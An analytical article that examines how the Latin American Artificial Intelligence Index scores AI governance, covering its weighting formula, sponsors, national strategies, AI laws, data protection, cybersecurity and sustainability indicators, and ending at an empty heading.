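# AI governance and regulation in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA)

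## What the index measures and how the governance score is calculated

The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, or ILIA after its Spanish name, compares the progress of countries in Latin America and the Caribbean in artificial intelligence (AI) each year. It gives each country a score from 0 to 100, based on three "dimensions". Enabling Factors covers digital infrastructure, data and human talent. Research, Development and Adoption covers universities, AI companies and the use of AI across the economy. Governance covers whether a country has a national AI strategy and an institution to carry it out, which AI laws and bills exist, and whether the country takes part in the international bodies that set AI standards and principles.

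News coverage focuses on the total score. In the fourth edition, published on 20 October 2026, Chile has 71.4 points, Brazil 68.4 and Uruguay 67. Brazil ranks first in the governance dimension, at least in the 2025 edition, and countries' governance scores are spread out in a way that the total tends to hide.

### Who makes the index and who pays for it

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which four Chilean universities founded, leads work on the index. Its partner and co-author is the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish), based in Santiago.

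The European Union paid for the 2025 edition through Global Gateway, its programme of investment abroad. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), the main report on that edition, also thanks Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as "key allies" and credits their staff with an essential part in keeping the index going. Two development banks, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF) and the Inter-American Development Bank, supported the study, as did ANID, Chile's state research funding agency, whose backing lets CENIA take on such projects. ECLAC published the report without a formal editorial review, with the usual notice that its views are the authors' and may differ from the UN's.

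Google and AWS have an obvious interest in what the report recommends. Two of its case studies are about their products, an AWS cloud service that kept Brazilian courts running after a flood and a Google traffic management system. The governance findings also call for faster permits and investment incentives for data centers, which both companies build. But none of the governance sub-indicators, the individual items on which a country earns points, rewards easy permits, and the ones about data centers concern sustainability. Any influence from the sponsors is therefore more likely to be in the commentary than in the governance scores.

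The index also has a Technical Advisory Committee, made up mostly of academics from the region. Some members work for AWS and Microsoft, and others work for governments that the index ranks, including those of Uruguay, Costa Rica, Panama and Chile. Government officials are useful members because they know which decrees and plans exist, but they also have a stake in the result.

### From 12 countries to 20

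The first edition, in 2023, covered 12 countries. It divided governance into the three parts still used today: vision and institutions, international links, and regulation (CENIA, 2023). The second, in 2024, added countries and indicators. According to ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), CENIA and ECLAC launched the third on 3 October 2025, with 19 countries and more than 100 sub-indicators.

The 2026 edition covers 20 countries, including the newly added Trinidad and Tobago. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) lists five countries from outside the region that are now used for comparison: Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore.

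CENIA and ECLAC sort countries into three bands by their total score. "Pioneers" have more than 60 points, "adopters" have between 35 and 60, and "explorers" have fewer than 35. In 2026 Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are the only pioneers. Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the scores of the ten adopters:

| Country | Total score, 2026 |
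|---|---|
| Colombia | 56.8 |
| Costa Rica | 56.0 |
| Argentina | 55.6 |
| Peru | 52.7 |
| Mexico | 52.0 |
| Ecuador | 51.8 |
| Dominican Republic | 45.1 |
| Panama | 39.3 |
| El Salvador | 37.9 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 35.5 |

The remaining seven countries are explorers: Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela. Trinidad and Tobago is only half a point above the cutoff of 35, so there is little reason to think it is fundamentally different from a country just below it.

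### The governance formula

The governance scores from here on are from the 2025 edition. Data enter the score as sub-indicators, which combine into indicators. The indicators combine into three subdimensions, and these combine into the governance score. CENIA's *Governance*, the index's web page on this dimension, lists 37 sub-indicators.

| Subdimension | Share of governance score | Share of total score | Sub-indicators | What they cover |
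|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and Institutionality | 50% | 12.5% | 21 | The national AI strategy, public participation in it, and a responsible institution |
| International Engagement | 20% | 5% | 2 | Participation in international standards work and in international committees |
| Regulation | 30% | 7.5% | 14 | AI laws and bills, data protection, cybersecurity, ethics and sustainability |

The calculation itself is a weighted average:

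Governance = 0.5 × Vision and Institutionality + 0.2 × International Engagement + 0.3 × Regulation

Brazil scored 96.3 on Vision and Institutionality, 100 on International Engagement and 82.45 on Regulation. Its governance score is therefore 0.5 × 96.3 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 82.45, or 92.9. Brazil lost most of the other seven points on Regulation.

The weights matter a great deal for a country with an uneven record, but hardly at all for one like Brazil, which does well on all three subdimensions. Brazil's score would still be 92.9 if the subdimensions counted equally.

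Mexico and Ecuador show the effect of the weighting most clearly. Both score above 60 on Regulation, but their governance scores are only about 37 and 35 because they score about zero on Vision and Institutionality, which makes up half of the total. A country that scores zero on that dimension cannot score above 50 overall. For example, a hypothetical country with 0 on Vision and Institutionality, 100 on International Engagement and 60 on Regulation would score 38, close to Mexico and Ecuador. If the three dimensions had equal weights, it would score 53.

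This makes the score very sensitive to whether a country has a national AI strategy. Of the 21 sub-indicators under Vision and Institutionality, 18 belong to the indicator on that strategy, including its age, budget, roadmap and the topics it covers. Without a strategy, most of these items have nothing to measure. Mexico could gain 25 governance points by going from zero to 50 on this subdimension, without passing a law. Whether a published strategy deserves that much credit depends on how much it changes what a government does, which the formula captures only through a few items such as budget and evaluation.

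International Engagement is sensitive because it has only two sub-indicators, which share 20 points of the governance score, an average of 10 each. The 14 sub-indicators under Regulation share 30 points, or about 2 each. A single record of participation in a standards committee can therefore outweigh several domestic legal protections.

The name "Regulation" is also a little misleading. Only one of its 14 sub-indicators is about AI laws and bills. Two are about personal data protection. Five are about cybersecurity and come from the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The other six are grouped under "Ethics and Sustainability". Two of these come from the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), a separate international survey, and the rest cover topics such as clean and affordable energy and the share of renewables in a country's energy supply.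 A country with large hydroelectric dams therefore gets some credit for them in its AI governance score. A Regulation score above 60, like Mexico's or Ecuador's, does not by itself show that a country regulates AI.

### The 2025 governance scores

Brazil leads by almost ten points. The right-hand column below shows a quarter of each governance score, which is the amount it adds to the country's total.

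| Country | Governance score, 2025 | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 92.9 | 23.2 |
| Chile | 83.2 | 20.8 |
| Uruguay | 77.7 | 19.4 |
| Costa Rica | 77.6 | 19.4 |
| Colombia | 76.0 | 19.0 |
| Peru | 74.4 | 18.6 |
| Argentina | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Regional average | 47.57 | 11.9 |
| Mexico | about 37 | about 9 |
| Ecuador | about 35 | about 9 |

If the bands for the total score applied to governance alone, the first seven countries in this table would be pioneers, whereas only three countries reached that band on the total score in 2025. Ecuador would be on the boundary between adopters and explorers.

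Only 3.3 points separate the governance scores of Uruguay, Costa Rica, Colombia and Peru, so their order should not be taken too seriously. A seven-point gain on Vision and Institutionality would raise a country's governance score by 3.5 points, enough to move Peru from the bottom of this group to the top. Uruguay's lead over Costa Rica is a negligible 0.1 points.

The gap between these seven countries and the rest is much more robust. If the regional average of 47.57 is a simple mean across the 19 countries, the other 12 average just under 30 points. Some of them must score well below that, because Mexico and Ecuador are above it. Hardly any country therefore scores near the regional average, which falls between a group of countries with strategies and institutions in place and a larger group where these are mostly missing or weak.

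### Why governance counts for a quarter

CENIA gives the 25% weight on its governance page but does not explain it. A modest weight fits the priorities of the 2025 edition, though this is at most a hint about the reason. In their introduction, Soto, the director of CENIA, and Durán, the executive director of the index, say the edition emphasizes adoption and human capital. They also complain that the region moves slowly on data and often prioritizes debates about regulation that may hold back useful technology.

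There is a reasonable case for keeping the weight low. Strategies and signatures on declarations cost little compared with computing power or doctoral programs, and a government can produce them quickly, so an index that gave them half of the total would reward paperwork. But a low weight also means that a serious weakness in governance barely affects the total. Mexico is about 37 points behind Peru on governance in the 2025 edition, which lowers its total by only about 9 points. Soto and colleagues found that Mexico and Brazil together have 68% of the region's active AI researchers, so Mexico can make up such a loss in other parts of the index. Anyone who wants to know how a country governs AI has to look at the governance score itself, and preferably at its three parts.

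The region scores slightly better on governance than on the other two dimensions combined. The average total score in 2025 was 42.98. Removing governance, which has a 25% weight, leaves an average of about 41.5, six points below the governance average. This fits Soto and Durán's complaint that enthusiasm for national AI policies has outpaced investment.

### Why scores from different years do not compare

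Soto and colleagues warn against comparing editions to see which countries have improved, because the 2025 results are "not fully comparable" with those of 2024. They added 28 sub-indicators across the index and changed some data sources, the method for filling gaps in the data, and normalization, the step that puts different kinds of data on the same scale.

The governance dimension changed along with the others. The methodological annex of *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), the companion volume with country profiles and methods, separately lists the governance sub-indicators that were added, removed and modified. It also has a section on corrections to scores since the second edition. Governance scores from different years can therefore be averages of different sub-indicators, even though the three subdimensions have kept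 their names since 2023.

Relative scoring adds to the problem, because a country can lose points without changing if its neighbors improve. The final scores reflect relative differences, so in 2025 Soto and colleagues began printing raw data beside them to let readers follow absolute progress too.

The ILIA report notes that the three pioneers kept roughly their 2024 positions with slightly lower scores, while Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru rose. It attributes the rises to both progress on existing sub-indicators and good results on new ones. Progress on existing sub-indicators is real improvement, but good results on new ones may only mean that the index now measures something these countries were already good at. The total score does not separate changes in a country's performance from changes in what the index measures, so the cause of the pioneers' small decline is also unclear from that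 score.

The index changed again in 2026, when TeleSemana reports that it added a measure of whether people can afford paid generative AI tools and broadened its measures of computing capacity and professional skills. Counts of national AI strategies are also hard to compare between editions. For 2025, CENIA counted nine countries out of 19 with a strategy and seven that had yet to define a roadmap or consolidate a strategy, leaving three in between. For 2026, TeleSemana gives the share with a strategy as 85%, or 17 out of 20. Part of this increase is probably real, because several governments were working on strategies in 2025. But eight more countries is a lot for a single year, and a looser definition of a strategy would also raise the count. The safe way to follow a country over time is to compare the underlying facts, such as whether a strategy exists and has a budget.

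### A Chilean index with Chile in first place

Chile has come first in all four editions of the index (Corvalán, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*). A Chilean center leads work on the index, a Chilean state agency supports that center, and Chilean government officials sit on the advisory committee. Readers could fairly ask whether Chile's involvement is a problem.

The governance scores are some evidence against crude favoritism toward Chile, because Brazil leads Chile by 9.7 points in the dimension where the team could most easily favor it. The team has the most room for judgment here, since much of the work consists of reading policy documents and deciding what they contain. ECLAC's role as co-author also helps, because it answers to many governments besides Chile's. The public annex explains how the team filled gaps, normalized the data, chose weights and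 built the more complex sub-indicators, so critics in other countries can check a score and dispute it.

Published rules let outsiders check whether the team followed its method, but the ranking, including first place, depends partly on choices that another team could reasonably have made differently. One such choice is the 25% weight given to governance. At that weight, Brazil's lead over Chile on governance is worth 2.4 points of the total score. Chile still finished ahead overall in 2025 because of its advantage in the other two dimensions, so a heavier weight for governance would have narrowed its lead. Nothing suggests that CENIA chose 25% to favor Chile.

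The team's familiarity with Chile is probably a bigger risk than favoritism toward it. The team is based in Santiago and knows Chile's AI policy well, including where to find the record of a public consultation or the mandate of a coordinating body. It is more likely to miss equivalent documents in Honduras or Jamaica, and countries earn no points for documents that nobody finds. The advisory committee has members from both countries, who should catch some of these omissions.

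## National strategies and institutions: what the review of policy documents shows

Half of the governance score comes from the Vision and Institutionality subdimension, and most of the evidence for it comes from people reading government documents. A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for AI and the bodies responsible for them. Because a strategy is policy rather than law, a government can usually adopt or abandon one without a vote in the legislature.

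### How a strategy earns points

For the 2025 edition, ECLAC collected the strategies, consulted international sources, surveyed its counterparts in several countries and then confirmed its findings with contacts in each one. The scores use information available in May 2025, but the country sheets, which Soto and colleagues published in 2026, include some later events.

The AI Strategy indicator is the simple average of 18 sub-indicators. The table gives the scoring rules for eight of them, seven of which were new in 2025.

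| Sub-indicator | 0 points | Partial credit | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | No strategy | In development: 50 | Officially adopted |
| Age | No strategy | 2019–2021: 33.3; 2022–2023: 66.7 | 2024–2025 |
| Issuing authority | No strategy | Directorate or office: 33.3; ministry: 66.7 | Presidency |
| Update | None | In progress: 50 | Done, or planned with a date |
| Budget | Not mentioned | Mentioned: 50 | Amount stated |
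| Roadmap | Not mentioned | None | Mentioned |
| Gender perspective | Absent | None | Present |
| Sustainability | Absent | None | Present |

The others include evaluation and coordination mechanisms, and whether the strategy covers subjects such as ethics, data, digital government, industry and international cooperation.

Most of these items are simple facts, and two careful readers would usually agree on them. Gender and sustainability leave more room for judgment, because a passing reference and a funded programme can both earn 100 points. The annex describes the coding but does not mention a second coder. The check with national contacts should catch strategies that ECLAC missed, but it is less likely to catch overly generous scores, since a government has little reason to correct them.

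The subdimension has two other indicators, which measure society's involvement in the strategy and whether a country has an institution responsible for AI policy. The annex confirms that the strategy indicator counts for 50% of the subdimension and the other two for 25% each. It mainly covers new or changed items and gives no scoring rule for these two indicators. This gap matters because the two indicators have only three sub-indicators in total, so each sub-indicator is worth at least 12.5 points of the subdimension, compared with 2.8 points for an item about the strategy.

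| Country | AI strategy (50%) | Public involvement (25%) | Institution (25%) | Vision and Institutionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 92.59 | 100 | 100 | 96.30 |
| Chile | 88.89 | 100 | 100 | 94.44 |
| Uruguay | 89.81 | 100 | 75 | 88.66 |
| Colombia | 87.04 | 75 | 50 | 74.77 |
| Argentina | 64.81 | 50 | 100 | 69.91 |
| Peru | 67.59 | 75 | 50 | 65.05 |
| Regional average | 38.84 | 32.89 | 39.47 | 37.51 |

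### Having a strategy matters more than its quality

Costa Rica (87.27), the Dominican Republic (65.74) and Cuba (47.69) are the only other countries with substantial scores. These three and the six in the table are the nine countries that had a strategy in 2025. The nine countries average about 77 and the other ten about 2, so the subdimension mostly measures whether a strategy exists.

Costa Rica's score on Vision and Institutionality rose from 6.25 in the 2024 edition to 87.27 after it formalized a strategy for 2024–2027. That increase accounts for about 10 of the just under 13 points the country gained in its total score, and the country moved from ninth place to fifth. Changes in method between the two editions are unlikely to explain an increase this large, and Soto and colleagues also attribute the improvement in governance to the new strategy.

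Costa Rica may well deserve credit for this, since agreeing on a national strategy takes work and can give ministries a common plan. But it received the points at the start of the strategy's term, before anyone could know whether the government would carry the strategy out.

### What the six strategies contain

**Brazil** has by far the largest budget. Its Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan in 2024, and the government adopted the final version in June 2025. The plan runs to 2028 and has 91 lines of action and a budget of 23 billion reais (about $4.5 billion) for infrastructure, training and governance. It names the bodies responsible for each action and provides for performance indicators, regular reports, audits and a mid-term review. An interministerial working group, universities, small businesses and civil society organizations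 help run it.

**Colombia** adopted its current National Artificial Intelligence Policy (CONPES 4144) in 2025, replacing a first version from 2019. The National Planning Department leads it and checks progress every six months. The policy runs to 2030 and has 106 actions, with deadlines and indicators. Its budget of 479 billion Colombian pesos (about $116 million) is a serious commitment by regional standards, but it comes to about $2 per inhabitant, compared with about $21 in Brazil.

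**Chile** has had a National Artificial Intelligence Policy since 2021. The Ministry of Science updated it in January 2025 through Decree 12, mainly revising the section on governance and ethics. The policy runs to 2031, and a committee drawn from several sectors coordinates the work. It has a detailed implementation plan but no overall budget, and the government expects to pay for it from public funds and international cooperation.

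Soto and colleagues write that this arrangement ensures flexibility. That is charitable, especially as they treat the lack of a budget in Argentina's strategy as a significant gap. They also list CENIA, the center that leads the index, among the bodies that carry out Chile's policy, which is one of the strategies under review. The scoring looks stricter than the prose, since Chile's 88.89 is exactly what a country would get if its strategy lost points only for being written by a ministry, dating from 2021 and having no budget.

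**Uruguay** has the second-highest strategy score, behind Brazil. Its strategy covers nearly all the subjects on ECLAC's list, including evaluation, coordination, gender and sustainability. Soto and colleagues identify the budget as the main weakness and rate it as intermediate. Uruguay also loses a quarter of the points for its institution.

**Peru** adopted its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2021. The strategy sets 75 goals and runs to 2026. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, wrote it. It includes evaluation mechanisms but no specific budget or detailed implementation plan. When the 2025 country sheets appeared, Peru was already working with UNESCO on a replacement.

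Argentina launched a plan in 2019 with 10 strategic areas and 70 goals, but has not continued or updated it since. The plan has no budget and does not explicitly address gender or sustainability. Argentina ranks ninth on the strategy indicator, last among the countries with a strategy.

### A budget is worth very little in the score

The lack of money is one of the main governance findings of the 2025 edition. In the main report, Soto and colleagues write that only a few of the nine countries had updated their strategies, set aside money to carry them out or drawn up workable implementation plans. They warn that the others risk having strategies that are only aspirational and losing credibility with their citizens. They want governments to align their strategies with national development plans and support them over the long term.

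The scoring barely reflects this concern. The budget is one of 18 items in an indicator that makes up half of the Vision and Institutionality subdimension. A country that goes from no budget to a stated amount gains 2.8 points on the subdimension, 1.4 on governance and about a third of a point on the total. Under the published rule, any amount counts the same, so Brazil's $4.5 billion and Colombia's $116 million each score 100 on the budget item.

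No item in the published rules depends on how much of a strategy's budget the government has spent. Similarly, a country gets full marks on the roadmap item for having a plan, whether or not anyone meets its deadlines. A practical reason is that ECLAC can check a document to see whether a strategy has a budget, while actual spending on AI is scattered across the accounts of many ministries and may be very hard to compare between 19 countries. Adding poor spending data might not improve the score. As the rules stand, a high score is evidence of good planning but only weak evidence that a government is doing what it planned.

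The preference for recent strategies has some justification, because a plan from 2019 predates the spread of generative AI and some of its priorities are probably out of date. The effect is also small. Replacing a 2021 strategy with one from 2025 adds less than one point to the governance score through the age item. Still, the rule gives a new and untested strategy more points for its age than an older one that a country has funded and followed for years. This is in tension with one of the 2026 edition's conclusions, reported by TeleSemana, that national strategies need to outlast governments.

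The points for issuing authority are harder to justify. A presidency may have more power to coordinate ministries, but a science ministry with money and staff could easily do more than a presidential office without them. The categories are also ambiguous in cases like Peru's, where the author is a secretariat within the prime minister's office. The secretariat could plausibly count as an office or as something close to a presidency.

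### Argentina's institution scores higher than Colombia's

The institution indicator gives Argentina 100 points, the joint highest score in the region, and Colombia 50. This is surprising because Soto and colleagues describe Colombia as a regional reference for its institutions, citing the Planning Department's monitoring, public reports and a national advisory council. They write that Argentina needs to bring its strategy into force and define how to implement it.

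One possible explanation is that Argentina has a body with a formal mandate for AI policy that fits the definition better than Colombia's planning department does. It is hard for an outsider to tell without a published scoring rule. But if this is the reason, the indicator mostly measures whether a mandate exists on paper, and a body can have a mandate while the strategy it should carry out is inactive.

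The consequences are large because the indicator has so much weight. Colombia leads Argentina by only 5 points on the subdimension. Swapping their institution scores would increase that lead to 30 points, which seems to better reflect the difference between a funded policy from 2025 and an abandoned plan from 2019. Argentina's 69.91 places it in the main report's advanced group for this subdimension. Soto and colleagues describe that group as countries with robust and active strategies, which does not match their own account of Argentina's plan.

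### Few governments consulted the public thoroughly

Public involvement is less common than strategies. The published ranks and averages imply that three countries scored 100 on this indicator, three scored 75, two scored 50 and the other eleven scored zero. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay scored highest, and Soto and colleagues single them out for robust public consultation, community workshops and ways to include all the relevant sectors. Most other countries with a strategy mention some form of participation, but their processes were more limited.

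The indicator probably distinguishes, at least roughly, a serious consultation from a token one. It is less informative about whether participants influenced the strategy, since a ministry can hold workshops across the country and then publish the strategy it had already written. Assessing influence would require comparing drafts from before and after the consultation, or checking whether the government answered the comments it received.

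Soto and colleagues also argue that more participatory design leads to policies with greater legitimacy and impact. This is plausible, but the governance scores cannot be used to test it because they measure neither legitimacy nor impact. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay also have strong institutions and well-developed strategies, so even if their policies turn out better than others, it would be hard to attribute this to consultation.

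### More strategies in 2026, but only two budgets

A looser definition of a strategy could explain some of the rise from nine strategies in 2025 to the 17 that TeleSemana's figure implies for 2026, but probably not most of it. In 2025, 12 countries scored above zero on the strategy indicator, nine with strategies and three with partial credit. Venezuela, for example, scored 2.78, which is the exact score for a country that has only a strategy in development. If the 2026 count included unfinished strategies like these, that would explain at most three of the eight additional countries.

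The other five would need to come from new work since May 2025, from the addition of Trinidad and Tobago, or from an even broader definition that accepts documents such as general digital agendas. New work probably accounts for at least some of them, since Soto and colleagues had already noted efforts under way in Panama. A list of the 17 countries with the title and adoption date of each strategy would show where the five come from.

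Only Brazil and Colombia have a budget to carry out their strategies, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). If the count of 17 countries with strategies is right, the other 15 have no budget for theirs. In other coverage of the 2026 edition, Corvalán reports a warning that strategies are advancing faster than their funding, and La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?* (2026) mentions gaps in carrying them out. TeleSemana's *¿Sabías de la paradoja de la IA en América Latina?* (2026), a podcast about the results, also discusses missing budgets.

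Brazil and Colombia already had budgets with stated amounts in the 2025 edition. As far as these figures show, the region gained up to eight strategies in a year but no additional country with a dedicated budget. Some governments may be paying for AI projects out of ordinary ministry budgets, as Chile plans to do, and a count of dedicated budgets would miss that spending. It would also include Brazil and Colombia even if they spent much less than they announced. Both countries' strategies provide for regular progress reports, which would be a good place to start checking what they spent.

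## AI laws and bills, data protection and cybersecurity: what the legal review shows

AI laws carry very little weight in ILIA's governance score, even within the Regulation subdimension. Yet a law, unlike a strategy, binds later governments and private companies until the legislature changes it.

### AI law makes up less than 1% of the index

Soto and colleagues give the weights of the four Regulation indicators in the main report on the 2025 edition. The other shares in the table are calculated from Regulation's 30% share of governance and governance's 25% share of the index.

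| Indicator | Share of Regulation | Share of governance | Share of the index | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 10% | 3% | 0.75% | ECLAC's review of laws and bills |
| Personal data | 20% | 6% | 1.5% | A law firm's database and official documents |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 6% | 1.5% | Global Cybersecurity Index (GCI) 2024 |
| Ethics and sustainability | 50% | 15% | 3.75% | GIRAI, energy statistics, and the team's review of data centers and government plans |

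A country that turns an AI bill into law gains 1.5 points on governance and less than 0.4 points on its total score.

| Country | AI regulation | Personal data | Cybersecurity | Ethics and sustainability | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 50 | 100 | 97.35 | 75.97 | 82.45 |
| Chile | 50 | 100 | 70.89 | 78.42 | 78.39 |
| Peru | 100 | 100 | 84.63 | 51.76 | 72.80 |
| Colombia | 50 | 100 | 66.57 | 64.24 | 70.43 |
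| Uruguay | 0 | 100 | 95.73 | 60.67 | 69.48 |
| Argentina | 50 | 100 | 51.87 | 41.19 | 55.97 |
| El Salvador | 100 | 100 | 37.71 | 35.68 | 55.38 |
| Regional average | 39.47 | 68.42 | 66.31 | 44.33 | 53.06 |

Nine countries score above 60, which puts them in the group that Soto and colleagues call advanced in regulation. Peru is the only one of the nine with an AI law. El Salvador also has an AI law but falls into the middle group. Uruguay ranks fifth in the region with neither an AI law nor a bill.

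The low weight is deliberate. Soto and colleagues argue that the mere existence of AI regulation is ambiguous, because regulation can either give developers and users certainty or stifle innovation, depending on its content. They also give governance as a whole a modest weight, arguing that the region's current maturity calls for more emphasis on the other two dimensions. The ambiguity of regulation is a good reason to give few points for the number of laws, but a much weaker reason to leave their content unexamined.

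### Any bill earns half marks

On the AI regulation indicator, a country gets 0 points if it has no legal initiative on AI, 50 if it has one in planning or in draft, and 100 if it has a law. This item appears as "risk mitigation" in the list of sub-indicators, but the score does not depend on whether a law mitigates any risks.

By this measure, two of the 19 countries had an AI law in 2025 and 11 had a bill. The other six, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Uruguay and Venezuela, had neither.

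Peru's Law 31814, in force since July 2023, is titled as a law to promote the use of AI for economic and social development, and it consists mostly of principles. The government issued the detailed regulations only in September 2025, after data collection for the index had ended, so Peru received full marks for the law before the regulations existed. El Salvador's Decree 234, from the first half of 2025, is also titled as a law to promote AI.

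Brazil's main bill, Bill 2338/2023, is more demanding. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it would ban some uses of AI and impose heavier duties on high-risk systems. Chile's government sent Congress a bill in May 2024 that also sorts AI systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. ILIA gives each bill half as many points as Peru's law.

Argentina and Colombia also score 50 because they had at least one bill under discussion. Colombia has since passed Law 2502 of July 2025, a narrow criminal provision that raises the penalty for impersonating someone with AI. The data are well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to which bills are still pending.

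Readers can infer almost nothing about the quality of bills from their number, and little about their chances of becoming law. In many legislatures a single member can introduce a bill, and most bills never become law. The scale gives the same 50 points to a first draft as to a bill that has passed one chamber. Where a country has several bills, Soto and colleagues consider the one that the executive sponsors or, if there is none, the one furthest along. This choice cannot affect the score, because every bill is worth 50 points.

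Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of these initiatives is not enough to understand their consequences, but they think it suggests a more mature debate. This is probably true on average, although Uruguay is an exception.

A more informative scale would not be hard to design, since the team already checks national strategies for 18 features. It could check whether a bill names a regulator, covers government agencies and lets people challenge automated decisions. The answers would distinguish enforceable rules from statements of principle, though they would not show that a law is good.

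El Salvador has no national strategy, but its law raises its governance score mainly by creating a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. An independent agency earns 75 points on the institution indicator, which adds 9.4 points to the country's governance score, compared with 3 points for having the law.

Argentina outscored Colombia on the institutions indicator because the scale gives 100 points when more than one institution is involved, as in Argentina, and 50 when a ministry is in charge, as in Colombia. Soto and colleagues assume that an arrangement with many institutions has wider reach and is more likely to produce coordinated policy. That may be right in general, but Argentina received full marks for an inactive plan, which suggests that the number of institutions is a poor measure of what they do.

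### Costa Rica lost points for updating its privacy law

Personal data protection is further along than AI law. Eleven of the 19 countries have both a data protection law and an authority to oversee it. Cuba and the Dominican Republic have a law but no general authority, while Costa Rica and Honduras have an authority but no qualifying law. Bolivia, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela have neither.

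To determine whether a country had a data protection authority, the ILIA team started with the law firm DLA Piper's database and then looked for official documents in each country. Where the two sources conflicted, it searched further for the most recent information. An authority had to cover data protection in general, so a body that handles only credit records, for example, did not count. These rules are sensible, and outsiders can easily check the results.

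Costa Rica's data protection score is harder to defend. The country has a law in force but scores zero because a bill to update it is before the legislature. Soto and colleagues explain in the methodological annex that a law counts as in force only if no such bill is pending. The existing law may well be inadequate, but under this rule a country with an equally outdated law and no plans to fix it would get 100 points.

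If the index gave Costa Rica credit for its existing law, the country would score about 80.6 on governance instead of 77.6 and would take third place from Uruguay. The rule is also inconsistent with how the index treats AI bills, since a pending AI bill earns a country points.

Most countries in the region use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as their reference. Costa Rica's reform aims to move closer to it, partly to ease digital trade with Europe. Soto and colleagues seem comfortable with this, although they warn elsewhere that rules designed in North America and Europe may not suit Latin America. These positions can both be right, because data protection has a longer history than AI regulation and companies that trade with Europe benefit concretely from compatible privacy rules.

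Privacy law also counts more than once. It affects the two sub-indicators on personal data, the legal part of the cybersecurity score, and a GIRAI score on data protection and privacy. A country with strong privacy law can therefore do quite well on Regulation before its rules on AI are counted.

### Cybersecurity laws are ahead of the capacity to use them

The GCI rates countries on five "pillars". The regional averages, on ILIA's scale, are very uneven:

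| Pillar | What it covers | Regional average |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Laws on cybercrime, data protection and critical infrastructure | 82.5 |
| Organizational | National strategies and agencies | 73.5 |
| Cooperation | Partnerships between agencies, companies and countries | 62.7 |
| Technical | Incident response teams and the adoption of standards | 57.1 |
| Capacity development | Awareness campaigns, education and incentives | 55.8 |

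Eighteen of the 19 countries score above 60 on legal measures, while Guatemala scores 35. Soto and colleagues nevertheless call cybersecurity one of the weakest parts of the region's AI ecosystem, because most countries lack the institutions and trained staff to deal with growing threats.

Honduras is the clearest example of a gap between cybersecurity law and practical capacity. It scores 87.2 on legal measures but zero on technical measures and 7.1 on capacity development. A law against hacking is of limited use to a hospital under attack if the country has no team to help it respond.

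Individual country scores need some caution. Argentina scores 9.7 on capacity development and Cuba 86.5, but the two countries are unlikely to differ that much in cybersecurity training and education. The GCI relies partly on what governments report, so a low score may reflect a poorly completed questionnaire. The gap between legal measures and the technical and capacity pillars is more credible because it appears in the regional averages.

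### Half of the Regulation score is about ethics and sustainability

The ethics and sustainability indicator is the simple average of six sub-indicators. Each makes up about 8% of the Regulation score, nearly as much as all AI laws and bills combined.

The two indicators from GIRAI come closest in this subdimension to assessing protections for people affected by AI. One covers data protection and privacy. The other covers the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems, where the region does badly. Ten countries score zero, including Uruguay and Mexico. Brazil scores 100, but only because ILIA scales the results to the best country in the region. Its original GIRAI score is 46.3.

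The GIRAI figures are also the same as in the 2024 edition, because the source had not published new ones. Cuba and Venezuela have no GIRAI scores, so the team estimated them. Cuba's estimate for AI safety is 27.2 points, higher than Colombia's score and well above those of the ten countries that GIRAI rated at zero. These estimates and a similar one for energy make up about a third of Cuba's Regulation score.

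The "clean and affordable energy" sub-indicator measures how much energy an economy uses per unit of output, not whether that energy is clean or affordable. It comes from the Network Readiness Index, an international comparison of digital readiness. Every country except Venezuela scores above 77, so it barely distinguishes between them. Countries get on average about 7 Regulation points from this sub-indicator and about 4 from AI laws and bills.

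A separate item measures the share of renewables in electricity generation. Paraguay ranks first with 100 points because of its large hydroelectric dams, while Mexico scores 21. Soto and colleagues note that the score indicates a country's potential to power AI cleanly, not its actual performance.

The remaining two items concern data centers more directly. Chile gets full marks for including sustainability in its digital infrastructure plans because its 2024 National Data Center Plan prioritizes energy efficiency and low environmental impact. No other country in the index has a policy specifically for data centers.

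Soto and colleagues name the Dominican Republic as the country with the highest share of data centers certified as sustainable, but they name Colombia in their comments on the scores. Their data support the first claim. About 75% of centers in the Dominican Republic meet recognized sustainability standards, followed by 67% in Peru and 62% in Ecuador. Colombia's share is 34%.

Colombia still comes first in the score because the team multiplies each share by a weight for the maturity of the country's data center industry. The weight is 1 for Colombia, 0.5 for Ecuador and 0.1 for the Dominican Republic. This is a reasonable way to prevent a country with a handful of certified centers from automatically coming first. But Soto and colleagues describe the Dominican industry as intermediate in maturity, and a weight of 0.5 would have put the country ahead of Colombia. That would add about 6.5 points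 to its Regulation score, more than the 5 points it gets for its AI bill.

### Too much regulation, or the wrong kind

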